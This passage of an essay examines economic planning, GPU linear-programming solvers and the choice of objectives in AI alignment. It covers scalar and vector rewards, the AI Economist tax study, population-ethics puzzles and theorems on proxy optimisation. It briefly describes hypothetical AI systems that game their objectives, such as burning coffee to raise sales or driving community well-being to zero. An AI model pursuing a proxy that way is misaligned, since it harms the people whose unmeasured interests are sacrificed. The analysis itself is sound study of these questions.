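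Some readers objected that Paul Cockshott had already shown the calculation to be easy. The 17-minute computation in the section on labour time is easy, but Shalizi replied that it solves a different problem. It assumes that planners have already decided how much of everything to make and have only one recipe for each product, then adds up the resources. Kantorovich's problem is to choose the quantities and the recipes, which is far harder. Cockshott's own paper *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* openly sets aside the question of how planners arrive at their requirements.

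It took 14 years for a solver to handle a problem of the size Shalizi had in mind. In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) solved a linear programme with 13.6 billion variables in 1,905 seconds (about 32 minutes). They used 76 graphics processors, the kind of chip developers also use to train AI models.

The gain came from a change of method as well as from faster chips. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *D-PDLP* that older solvers had to factorise enormous matrices, which takes a lot of memory and is hard to divide among processors. Newer solvers use simpler steps that experts had long thought too inaccurate for general use, according to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025). These solvers start with a provisional plan and provisional prices, and correct each in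 turn.

In the workshop, suppose the provisional plan is 60 heaters and 50 blankets and both prices are 1. The plan needs 110 hours and 170 kilowatt-hours, more of both than the workshop has, so the solver raises both prices, say to 1.1 and 1.2. A heater now costs 3.5 points and is worth 3, while a blanket costs 2.3 and is worth 2, so the solver plans fewer of both in the next round. This is very close to what Lange wanted his board to do, except that the shortages occur inside the computer and nobody has to queue.

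The record doesn't show that anyone could plan a national economy in this detail. The problem was an artificial one about routing flows through a network, with 13.6 billion variables but only 2 million constraints. An economic plan would need a separate balance for each good in each place, which comes to about 12 billion constraints. The most that Deza and colleagues handled in any problem was 163 million. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. They solved one problem with more than a billion variables in ten minutes, but of two others with 32 million, one took eight hours and they failed to solve the other.

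Still, a thousand years is no longer a reasonable estimate of the time needed to compute a plan. Shalizi had said that the difficulty was one of scale, not principle, and the new solvers can handle larger problems. The number of equations is now a weak argument against planning.

### What AI can find out

The solvers' 32 minutes don't include the time needed to prepare the input, which is the hard part for an economy. Each recipe and each stock has to be correct. Soviet managers inflated their requests, and Shalizi saw no good mathematical remedy for people who lie to planners. Gardner similarly faults Kantorovich's school for never dealing with the Soviet system's information problems.

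Modern AI has reopened the argument because it can process far more than tables of figures. Acemoglu (2023) suggests that even if Hayek was right about decentralisation, AI may have fundamentally changed the situation. Dapprich and Greenwood argue in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* that technological advances affect whether socialist planning is feasible, and that the debate has already changed in response to them.

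Economists in Mises's tradition mostly reply that the problem isn't a lack of computing power. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that computing can't replace the process by which competitors discover what is worth making. Kiesling distinguishes computation, which operates on data, from economic calculation, which requires people to judge what they would have to give up. On this view data are only a partial record of such judgements. The preprint *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* likewise argues that the models behind today's chatbots don't make Hayek's problem obsolete. Mises Wire's *AI Lacks the Entrepreneurial Intelligence to Plan an Economy* presents a popular version of the case, based on what entrepreneurs can do that AI can't.

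Technology has weakened Hayek's argument about some kinds of knowledge. Many facts that his shipper and foreman carried in their heads are now stored in computers. Software tracks where ships are and how full they are, and a sensor may detect a failing lathe before the foreman does. An AI system that runs a warehouse can learn that one supplier is always late in winter, and can pass on its records more easily than a human manager can. Kiesling's claim that AI can't react to data without knowledge grounded in human thinking seems too strong for cases like these.

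It has helped less with things that nobody knows yet. Whether people will pay $300 for a folding bicycle isn't recorded anywhere until somebody offers them one. An AI planner could predict the answer from similar products or run a trial sale. But if it has to run trial sales for everything new, and let people refuse, it is using a market to get its information.

Even with better data collection, a manager whose supplies depend on a report still has a reason to distort it, whether an official or an AI system reads it.

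Soviet history does little to settle whether calculated prices can replace market prices. In 1990 Heilbroner, who had once sided with Lange, said that "Mises was right" and cited the misallocation that Soviet pricing had produced. But officials had set those prices and rejected the ones Kantorovich proposed, so his method was never tried nationally.

### An economy without workers

If AI took over production completely, managers would no longer have human reasons to slant their reports, and no human foreman would hold knowledge he couldn't put into words. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) considers such an economy, in which AI does all the manufacturing and managing and people only consume.

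His model is a version of Kantorovich's. Each process k runs at some rate z_k and turns some goods into others. The net output of good *i* is

x_i = Endow_i + Σ_k z_k (Out_k,i − In_k,i)

where Endow_i is the amount that nature supplies, and Out and In are what a process makes and uses up when it runs at a rate of one. Some goods go to consumers, and their prices are whatever makes people buy exactly the amount on offer. Others, such as engines that only car factories use, never reach a shop. These get shadow prices from the optimisation.

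McAllester shows that no small change can improve an economic plan if and only if there are shadow prices at which every running process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. Improving the plan here means raising the value of consumption, measured at current prices. A central computer that optimises the whole economy and many AI agents that each pursue profit can therefore arrive at the same plan. The result covers only small changes, so a very different plan might be much better.

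The consumer prices serve the same purpose as the planners' points in the workshop. McAllester compares buying to voting, and admits that the rich get more votes. He thinks prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, but he leaves fairness out of the mathematics. Market prices also omit costs such as pollution. So even when no people work in production, the objective still comes from people, through a procedure that somebody chose.

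That procedure has an advantage over a fixed list of points because it can respond to scarcity. Suppose heaters sell for 5 and blankets for 2, and the system stops making blankets. As blankets become scarce, their price will probably rise, and once it passes 2.5, making them becomes worthwhile again. An optimiser with fixed values of 5 and 2 would never make another blanket. The procedure has this advantage only if the system keeps measuring prices, as McAllester says it must.

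The exact wording of the objective also matters. McAllester worries in general terms about "alignment vulnerabilities", ways an automated economy might drift from what people want, and pursuing total sales could create one. If 100 sacks of coffee sell at $1 each and 60 would sell at $2 each, burning 40 sacks raises total sales from $100 to $120. An AI system that pursued total sales and could foresee its effect on prices would burn the coffee, much as the Dutch East India Company did. McAllester's condition values each small change at the current price, so the burnt coffee counts as a loss.

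With values of 5 and 2, the plan without blankets meets all of Koopmans's conditions, and the planners could not learn from the solver's output that people are cold at night. As Shalizi puts it, "maximize the objective function" is a rule that "does not help pick an objective function". Applying this to reward design is an inference, but it follows closely from the workshop. A training algorithm that gives warmth too much weight relative to accuracy will find the best behaviour for those weights, and a more powerful algorithm will only find it more reliably.

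AI can help estimate what people want, and reward models already do this by learning from people's choices. But someone has to decide whose choices the model learns from and whether those choices are a good guide to what benefits people. Using a formula doesn't avoid these decisions. Karadimas (2023) points out that people's preferences don't always follow standard measures such as the quality-adjusted life year, which combines length of life and health in one number. He argues that advanced AI doesn't overcome this problem.

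Computation can also show people what an objective would lead to. Koopmans discussed whether planners should give less weight to the welfare of future generations, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey had rejected on ethical grounds. Koopmans preferred not to settle the question entirely in advance. He thought most decision makers would first want to know what a given objective would make them do. A solver can compute this for each set of weights, and people who see that weights of 5 and 2 would leave them without blankets can reject those weights before anyone acts on them.

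## One welfare number for AI, and the case for several

People who reject one set of weights still have to act on another, and so does an AI system that acts for them. If it gives a hospital's last free bed to one patient, another has to wait, whether or not anybody wrote down a rule for comparing the two. Supporters of a single number argue that any agent that chooses consistently already behaves as if it had one, so its designers may as well write it down and examine it.

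### From a ranking to a number

The argument rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem assumes that preferences between gambles, as well as between guaranteed outcomes, satisfy four axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains some of the axioms with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

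Completeness means that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers an apple to a banana, and a banana to chocolate, also prefers the apple to the chocolate. Otherwise a trader could charge it a penny for each swap and bring it back to the option it started with. Independence means that an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate. Continuity means that some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as getting the banana for sure.

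The number comes from the continuity axiom. Suppose the apple scores 1 and the chocolate scores 0. If the person is equally happy with a certain banana or a gamble with a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, the banana scores 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that when preferences satisfy all four axioms, such scores exist for every outcome, and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average score. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

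Choices between gambles supply information that Neurath thought a ranking could not. In his harder case with two farmers, a ranking of four lives couldn't show whether the best and worst together were better than the two in between. A planner answers that question by saying whether they would rather toss a coin between the best and worst lives or between the two middle ones. Neurath might have replied that the answer partly reflects how much the planner dislikes risk, which isn't obviously the same as how much better one life is than another.

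### One number for many people

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi extended the theorem from one person to a society. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the four axioms and that the preferences of a planner who acts for everyone do too. Suppose also that whenever every person is indifferent between two options, so is the planner. Harsanyi proved that the planner's score must then be a weighted sum of the people's scores (plus a constant, which makes no difference):

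W = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2 + … + w_n U_n

where U_i is person *i*'s score and w_i is the weight on that person. If the planner also favours any change that helps somebody and hurts nobody, every weight is positive. This is a surprisingly strong result, because none of the assumptions mentions adding people's welfare together.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose a town can build a clinic or a library. Ann scores the clinic 1 and the library 0, while Ben scores them 0 and 1. With equal weights the two projects tie. But the size of Ben's unit is arbitrary, so 0 and 10 describe his preferences just as well, and with those scores equal weights favour the library. Ben's choices between gambles don't show whether he cares ten times as much as Ann or merely has a scale with bigger numbers, so somebody has to make that comparison on other grounds.

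Critics have also disputed whether a planner should satisfy the axioms. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that they leave no room for fair procedures. Suppose one kidney is available and the planner is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben. The independence axiom then requires the planner to be indifferent between either choice and a coin toss. Many people think the coin toss is better, because it gives both patients a chance. A defender can count "Ann got it by a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Ann simply got it". The theorem then still applies, but the planner's score has to cover how decisions are made as well as what they lead to.

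Some welfare measures use weights set by convention. A life-satisfaction year, or WELLBY, is one extra point on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction for one person for one year. In 2021, British Treasury guidance valued it at about £13,000. By this measure, raising one person from 2 to 7 for a year counts the same as raising five people from 7 to 8 for a year.

Comparing longer lives with happier ones requires another convention, the satisfaction level at which a life is no better than no life at all. Suppose a drug gives 100 people an extra year at a satisfaction of 7, and for the same money a counselling service raises 600 people's satisfaction by one point for a year. The service is worth 600. The drug is worth 700 if the level is set at 0, but 500 if it is set at 2. People who use the measure have to pick the level, and in this example their choice determines which programme gets the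 money.

### Rewards that add up over time

Developers of reinforcement learning rely on a further claim about single numbers, called the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that people can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward received over time. This goes beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem because the theorem scores a whole history, whereas a learning system usually gets a separate reward at each step.

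Bowling and colleagues prove exactly what the hypothesis requires. Given their reading of its terms, it holds if and only if preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, which lets them write the value of a step *t* followed by a history *h* as

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is a discount on whatever follows. A step can therefore make everything after it matter less, but it can't change which of two continuations is better.

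Ordinary goals can break this condition. Suppose a kitchen robot's owner wants fish for lunch and meat for dinner, or the reverse. The better dinner then depends on what lunch was, so a reward for dinner that ignores lunch can't favour the right dinner in both cases. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks no such memoryless reward exists, and gives efficient methods for checking whether one does and, if so, constructing it.

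The remedy is to let the reward for dinner depend on lunch. In general, the first four axioms are enough for a scalar reward if each step's reward is the change in the score of the whole history so far. In practice, though, a system may not be able to remember its whole history.

A scalar reward cannot express every goal that includes a limit. Suppose a driverless taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its average risk at or below 1 unit a day. Fast driving earns 10 with a risk of 2, and careful driving earns 5 with no risk, so the taxi should drive carefully. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether it spends the day in the garage. Planning to drive fast if it gets out has an average risk of 1, which is allowed, and earns 5 on average, against 2.5 for careful driving, so fast driving is now the better plan. The coin toss applies equally to both plans but reverses their ranking,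 which violates independence, a condition that any scalar reward must satisfy.

Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that such goals fall outside the hypothesis. In the taxi's case, the reversal seems to count against the goal more than against the axiom. The chance that the taxi might have stayed at home doesn't make fast driving any safer for a passenger. A limit on a total, such as a city's yearly emissions, makes more sense. A planner can often replace that limit with a shadow price per tonne, but the right price changes with circumstances.

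### Rewards from the world

Reward models learn from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that this limits what a system can learn, because it can't discover strategies that the judges don't recognize as good. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. In their example, a person who has eaten a cake can judge it better than an expert who has read the recipe.

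They list dozens of possible signals, including profit, exam results, carbon dioxide levels, hunger and likes. A neural network would take in the system's interactions with the user and the world and output one scalar reward. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for someone who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for someone learning Spanish. The user's reported satisfaction would then adjust the network.

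This proposal uses a different scalar for each user and goal rather than one measure of everybody's welfare, but it still requires exchange rates. If an evening walk adds 4,000 steps but shortens sleep by half an hour, the network has to treat either the steps or the sleep as worth more. Heart monitors and pedometers measure sleep and steps accurately, but they don't measure the exchange rate between them, just as electricity meters didn't provide Technocracy with a rate between platinum and steel.

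Grounding improves on prejudgement when people can recognise a good result but don't know how to reach it. It helps less when people disagree about which results are good. Silver and Sutton expect that developers could often correct a bad reward function by trial and error, much as people revise the goals they set one another, but they add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

### A tax policy trained on a product

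Zheng, Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built an AI system that optimises a social welfare number (*The AI Economist*, 2020). They simulated a small economy in which four AI agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The least skilled agent earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Each agent learns to maximise its utility, which rises with its coins at a diminishing rate and falls with its work.

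Another AI system, the planner, sets income tax rates in ten periods per game, and the game shares the revenue equally among the agents. The planner can't observe their skill or effort. It also learns by reinforcement, and its reward at each step is the change in

social welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, which the team rescaled so that equality is 1 when every agent has the same number of coins and 0 when one agent has them all.

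The agents and the planner learn at the same time, so each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. To stop the training from collapsing, the team introduced work costs and taxes gradually, and let the agents practise under random taxes before the planner began to optimise. The agents divided up the work without instructions. The least skilled gathered and sold materials, while the most skilled bought the materials and built with them.

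The AI planner's taxes scored 16% higher on equality times productivity than taxes set by a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with no taxes, equality rose by 47% and productivity fell by 11%. When people recruited online played the game for money, the AI's taxes did about as well as the Saez formula on this measure.

A year later, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a second paper called *The AI Economist*, reported gains over the Saez formula of more than 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. In a much simpler economy without trade, the planner set nearly the same taxes as the formula. The difference in the larger game came mostly from trade. A higher tax on the top earner led that agent to buy fewer materials, which lowered the incomes of the two poorest agents, and the Saez formula ignores such effects. *TaxAgent* (2025) later replaced the trained planner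 with a language model, which also beat the Saez formula in its tests.

These are achievements in optimisation, but they don't show that the planner was optimising the right thing. Multiplying equality by output sets a trade-off between them, even though the formula contains no explicit weights. An equality of 0.5 with 100 coins scores 50, and so does an equality of 0.25 with 200 coins, so halving equality cancels out doubling output. A loss of 0.01 in equality cancels a gain of about 2 coins in the first economy and about 8 in the second.

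The formula also contains weights on people. Zheng and colleagues don't present it this way, but with four agents, a little algebra turns the product into

2 × poorest + 1⅓ × second poorest + ⅔ × second richest + 0 × richest

where each term is that agent's number of coins. For example, agents with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins have a productivity of 100 and an equality of ⅔, which makes 66.7. The weighted sum is 20 + 26.7 + 20 + 0, also 66.7. If the richest agent gets 10 more coins and keeps them, productivity rises to 110, equality falls to about 0.61, and the product stays at 66.7. With ten agents, the weights fall in nine equal steps from 2 to 0.

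Those weights are defensible, since an extra coin does more for a poor agent than for a rich one. But few readers would guess from the words "equality times productivity" that the richest agent's coins count only to the extent that taxes and trade pass them on to others. The formula also breaks Harsanyi's condition, because it counts coins and not effort. If every agent worked longer for just enough extra pay to offset the effort, they would all be indifferent to the change, but the planner could score it as a gain.

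The second paper also used an objective it calls utilitarian, which averages the agents' utilities after dividing each by the agent's pre-tax income. An agent with a tenth of another's income therefore gets ten times the weight. Classical utilitarians give everyone the same weight, so readers can't infer these weights from the name, just as they can't infer Owen's rates from the word "hours".

The choice of objective changed which policy looked better. The Saez taxes always beat a simplified version of American federal taxes on the "utilitarian" measure, but the federal version often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. Zheng and colleagues present the freedom to choose any objective as an advantage of their method, and say the results aren't ready for use in real policy.

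### Keeping the objectives apart

Sutton, Silver and two colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising a scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence in general. They imagined an agent that earns a point for each round pebble and has to master tides, tools and persuasion to collect more of them. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that such an agent would be dangerous. They argued that designers should instead use vector rewards for objectives such as safety, speed and energy use.

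Part of the case for several numbers is that a weighted sum can rule out a good compromise. Suppose a city is choosing between three budgets. The first scores 10 for health and 0 for schooling, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 on both. If health gets a weight of w and schooling 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so the third budget never has the highest total, even though most people would probably prefer it.

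This is a good objection to fixed exchange rates, but not to using a single number. If the city multiplies the two scores, the balanced budget gets 16 and the others get 0. The objection is also weaker when the city can alternate between budgets. If it used the first budget one year and the second the next, each service would average 5, which beats 4 and 4 as long as people can wait a year for a doctor.

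Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no scalar can represent a strict priority, such as ranking options by safety and using speed only to break ties. This is true if safety and speed can take any value on a continuous scale. But computers store a finite number of digits, so a designer can get the same ranking by giving safety a large enough weight. As with the wartime priority for tanks, the harder question is whether anyone wants a rule that would give up any amount of speed for the smallest gain in safety.

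Their best argument is that separate figures make it easier to change priorities. Suppose a delivery system has learned each route's duration, energy use and safety as three separate figures. If energy becomes scarce, the system can apply new weights at once. A system that has only received totals can't identify which routes scored badly because of energy, so it has to learn again. Separate figures also help people investigate an accident, because they can see which objective the system sacrificed and how much it gained on the others.

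Vamplew and colleagues would therefore have the system work out the best behaviour for many possible trade-offs, then have people choose one and review the results. The system could also stop and ask people when it meets a trade-off unlike any it has seen. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory whose system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the parrot flies straight into the machinery, the system has no time to ask, so it has to act on some rule, and people can review the decision only afterwards. The proposal includes a utility function or a similar mechanism for trading one objective against another in such cases.

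They also draw on biology, writing that something like a common currency may exist in the brain, but that the "exchange rate" between it and needs such as food and water shifts with circumstances. A single number can also allow for this if hunger and thirst are among its inputs. The evidence counts against a constant rate between food and water, which few people would defend.

### Judgements that no score can fit

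Some critics argue that people's moral judgements don't form a consistent ranking. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) draws on proofs in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the best-known puzzle in the field. The table gives a version with invented figures, in which any life above 0 is worth living.

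| Population | People and their welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 |
| B | The same 100 at 11, and 900 more at 1 | 2,000 |
| C | The same 1,000 people, all at 3 | 3,000 |

B seems better than A, since the original people gain and the added people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because everyone in it is equally well off and the total is higher. But many people think A is better than C, where nobody has more than a meagre life. No single score can match all three judgements, because a score that rises from A to B and from B to C must be higher for C than for A.

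Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as those that support medical decisions or control weapons, shouldn't use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. They should instead represent uncertainty about which outcome is better, and Eckersley proves lower limits on that uncertainty. A simple limit of this kind follows from the fact that the three judgements can't all be right. Their probabilities of being wrong must add up to at least 100%, so at least one of those probabilities must be at least a third.

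The puzzle also arises without a scalar, however. A parliament or a vector-based system that had to choose among A, B and C would still have to go against one of the judgements. A system that is uncertain between moral theories needs a rule too. If it assigns a probability of one-third to one theory and two-thirds to another, it could average their verdicts, but only with an exchange rate between them. Eckersley's argument works better as a reason for caution. A system that treats a score as certain will pursue it even where thoughtful people feel torn, while an uncertain one has reason to check with them first.

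Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, find circles in everyday choices too. A student might judge universities on three criteria and prefer whichever wins on two of them. Princeton can then beat Stanford, Stanford beat Yale, and Yale beat Princeton. They also discuss a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, in which most people prefer a certain $1 billion to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 billion, a 10% chance of $2 billion and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $2 billion to an 11% chance of $1 billion. If nothing scores 0, the first choice implies

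0.11 × score($1 billion) > 0.10 × score($2 billion)

and the second implies the reverse. No scores fit both.

Bowling and colleagues answer that what people do differs from what they want, and that their theorem is about goals that people can state consistently. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a developer who has only people's choices to learn from. The usual formula for reward models treats inconsistent choices as random slips, but the Allais pattern is too regular to be random. The developer still has to decide which of the two choices is the mistake, if either is.

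Kloumann and Tygert would replace the single objective with something closer to law, in which people prohibit certain acts and trusted judges settle conflicts case by case. They compare this to medicine, where a doctor tries to bring many test results into their normal ranges rather than maximise one health score. The doctor may let one result wait to improve another that matters more for this patient, which is still a trade-off but not one made at a fixed rate. This can work very well for a few hundred patients. An AI system that advises millions would need a huge number of judges or a way to predict their rulings, and a model that predicts rulings can easily become another reward model. Kloumann and Tygert accept a scalar objective for simple jobs such as vacuuming a floor.

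### Many systems with agreed standards

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the aim of satisfying preferences, whether with one number or several. They argue that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, some of which can't be measured on a common scale, and that a utility function leaves out the reasons behind the preferences it records. It also doesn't show which preferences deserve to be satisfied. For example, a bully's wish to humiliate somebody might count as much as the victim's wish to be left alone.

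"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes many AI systems, each following standards that the affected people have agreed for its role, instead of one powerful system that serves humanity's combined preferences. A tutoring system would meet the standards for a good tutor and a hospital's system those for good care, so nobody would have to measure the value of algebra lessons and hip replacements in the same unit.

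One objection to combining everyone's preferences is that the calculation is intractable. Another is that people would have reasons to misreport what they want. Opponents of central planning raised both, and faster computers have weakened only the first.

Recent work mostly develops the institutional side of this view. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, compare a reward function to an incomplete contract, which can't cover every situation, and suggest filling the gaps as people do, with norms and laws. They also see a role for welfare economics, including versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback that optimise a social welfare function. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. A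 transparent system that does precisely what it was built to do can still serve one group while harming others, which in Harsanyi's terms may mean that it gives people the wrong weights.

Dividing the work among many systems limits the damage from any one bad objective, but the systems will often draw on the same money, electricity and staff. If the hospital's system will spend £50,000 to prevent an injury and the road authority's will spend only £5,000, moving money from the first to the second would probably prevent more injuries at no extra cost. The factory managers who valued coats differently made the same mistake. Negotiated standards could include a common rate for such cases, and people could still refuse to put a rate on anything else.

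### When neither option is better

One reply to all these critics is that a vector of scores doesn't determine a choice. Ten separate scores may inform a decision, but the system still has to choose one action, and if its choices are consistent, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem lets us represent them with a single number. This is right up to a point. A single scalar can represent any complete and consistent ranking of a finite list of outcomes, however subtle the values behind it.

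A single welfare number can't represent an incomplete ranking. In the earlier village example, plan A yields 100 loaves and 10 coats, and plan B yields 60 loaves and 16 coats. Suppose the villagers can't say that either is better. If they thought the plans exactly equal, one extra loaf would settle the matter in favour of A. But they would probably be just as torn between B and an improved A with 101 loaves. No scores can represent that attitude, because B would have to score the same as both versions of A, although the improved version is plainly better than the original.

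Defenders of completeness warn that an agent that can't rank every pair of options can lose out. A village that starts with 101 loaves and 10 coats might swap them for plan B, since neither is better, and later swap B for plan A, which has one loaf fewer than the village started with, for the same reason. It has then given up a loaf for nothing. But the village can avoid this if it remembers what it had and refuses anything plainly worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly hold that agents without a complete ranking can avoid exploitation, and that designers needn't aim for complete consistency.

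They mention utilities with a range of values as one way to describe such an agent. Suppose the villagers agree only that a coat is worth between 5 and 8 loaves. Plan A scores higher than plan B at the lower rate and B scores higher at the upper rate, so the range doesn't settle which plan is better. Plan C, with 80 loaves and 15 coats, scores 155 at the lower rate, against 150 for A, and 200 at the upper rate, against 188 for B. It also beats both at every rate in between, so the village can choose it without agreeing on exactly what a coat is worth.

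An AI system could work the same way, acting when every reasonable rate gives the same answer and asking people when the answers differ. A wide range of rates would make it ask too often to be useful, while a narrow range would be close to using a single number and might exclude the true rate. If nobody comes up with a plan C, the villagers still have to choose between A and B, perhaps by taking a vote.

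## What happens to values the unit leaves out

A single exchange rate and a range of rates both cover only the things somebody thought to list. Suppose the village has counted loaves and coats but not how warm the houses will be, and baking uses up the firewood that heats them. A planner who wants as many loaves and coats as possible will keep sending firewood to the ovens, because the accounts show more bread and no loss. The better the planner does this job, the colder the houses get, so the plan with the highest total may not be even roughly the best one. Keeping loaves and coats as separate numbers wouldn't help, since warmth isn't on that list either.

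### Paying with what nobody counts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) generalise the firewood story in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several features of the world, each measured by a number, and their true utility rises with each feature. A robot maximises a proxy that rises with only some of them. Raising any feature uses up limited resources, and each feature has a floor below which it can't fall. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its floor.

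The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has maximized the proxy while one omitted feature is still above its floor. Lowering that feature slightly frees some resources without changing the proxy. The robot can spend those resources on a feature that the proxy counts, which raises the proxy, so the proxy wasn't at its maximum. This holds however much people value the omitted feature and however little the robot gains by sacrificing it.

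Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality. The starting figures in this table are invented, and no feature can fall below 0.

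| | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The site improves at first. After that, each further gain in revenue and quality is outweighed by the loss of diversity and well-being it causes, but the proxy keeps rising.

The proof assumes that every feature competes with the others for resources, but real features sometimes help one another. A planner who counts only steel still has a reason to feed the steelworkers, because starving workers make less steel. The planner would keep their health at the level that produces the most steel, which could be well below what the workers would choose but above the minimum. The theorem is therefore most worrying for things the optimiser doesn't need.

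### When the sacrifice does harm

Even a feature at its minimum isn't necessarily a bad sign. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", and the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a case where it is the best possible one. Two features x and y can add up to at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. Maximising the proxy gives x = 0 and y = 5, which also maximises true utility, because a unit of y uses as much of the limit of 5 as a unit of x and is worth twice as much.

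Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition, which Neth calls Compactness, to guarantee harm. Roughly, it requires that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually either runs out of resources or makes things worse than any given level. This tends to hold when each further increase in a feature adds less value or uses more resources than the last. If it does hold, and an omitted feature's floor is low enough, fully optimising the proxy leaves people arbitrarily badly off.

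Neth thinks this is the wrong condition and shows why with a small example. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true value is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each extra unit of either costs twice as much as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 of each, worth 6.64. Because beauty is hard to measure, the optimiser maximises happiness alone. The table shows one route it might take from a start of (3, 3). It uses up the spare resources and then begins to cut beauty.

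| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

People end up with a value of 4.25, which is worse than if nobody had optimised anything. If they start at (2, 2) instead, which is worth 4, the same optimisation also ends at 4.25 and leaves them slightly better off. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimisation helps or harms people.

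The loss is limited here because beauty can't fall below 0. If it could fall to −10, the optimiser would push it there to raise happiness by just 0.07, to 4.32, and the total would drop to −5.68. Anyone who leaves something out of an AI objective therefore needs to ask how bad its worst level is. If the score for an automated tutor omits wit, the worst result is a dull lesson, but the worst result of omitting the pupil's safety is far more harmful.

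Compactness is also too strict, because it excludes any measure of utility with a lower limit. Suppose someone rescales true value to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better. The optimiser does the same damage as before, but Compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, every best feasible state has at least one omitted feature above its floor, so maximising the proxy can't lead to any of them. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present, so maximising the proxy leaves things worse than doing nothing would. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points because the best state contains beauty, while Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

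These figures also show how much it is worth giving up to measure the missing feature. Optimising happiness alone falls short of the best state by about 2.4, so people who start at (2, 2) should measure beauty and include it if that means giving up less than 2.4, and otherwise optimise happiness alone. People who start at (3, 3) already have 6, so they should measure beauty only if that means giving up less than about 0.64, and otherwise stay where they are.

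Actual Balance is more plausible than Compactness, but it assumes much of what the argument is meant to show. Once we grant that nothing could make up for losing a feature entirely, the theorem only has to show that the optimiser will remove it. We have to judge whether the assumption is true for each omitted feature. It is easy to accept for the accuracy of medical advice, but harder for the scenery around a village that is short of food, where people might reasonably give up the view for a harvest. Neth counts GDP among the proxies that can fail in this way, and a very poor country may be closer to (2, 2) than to (3, 3). The proofs also cover only where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there.

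### Rare but enormous errors

A proxy that leaves nothing out can still go wrong if it measures badly. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They ask what happens to G when someone selects only the options with the highest M.

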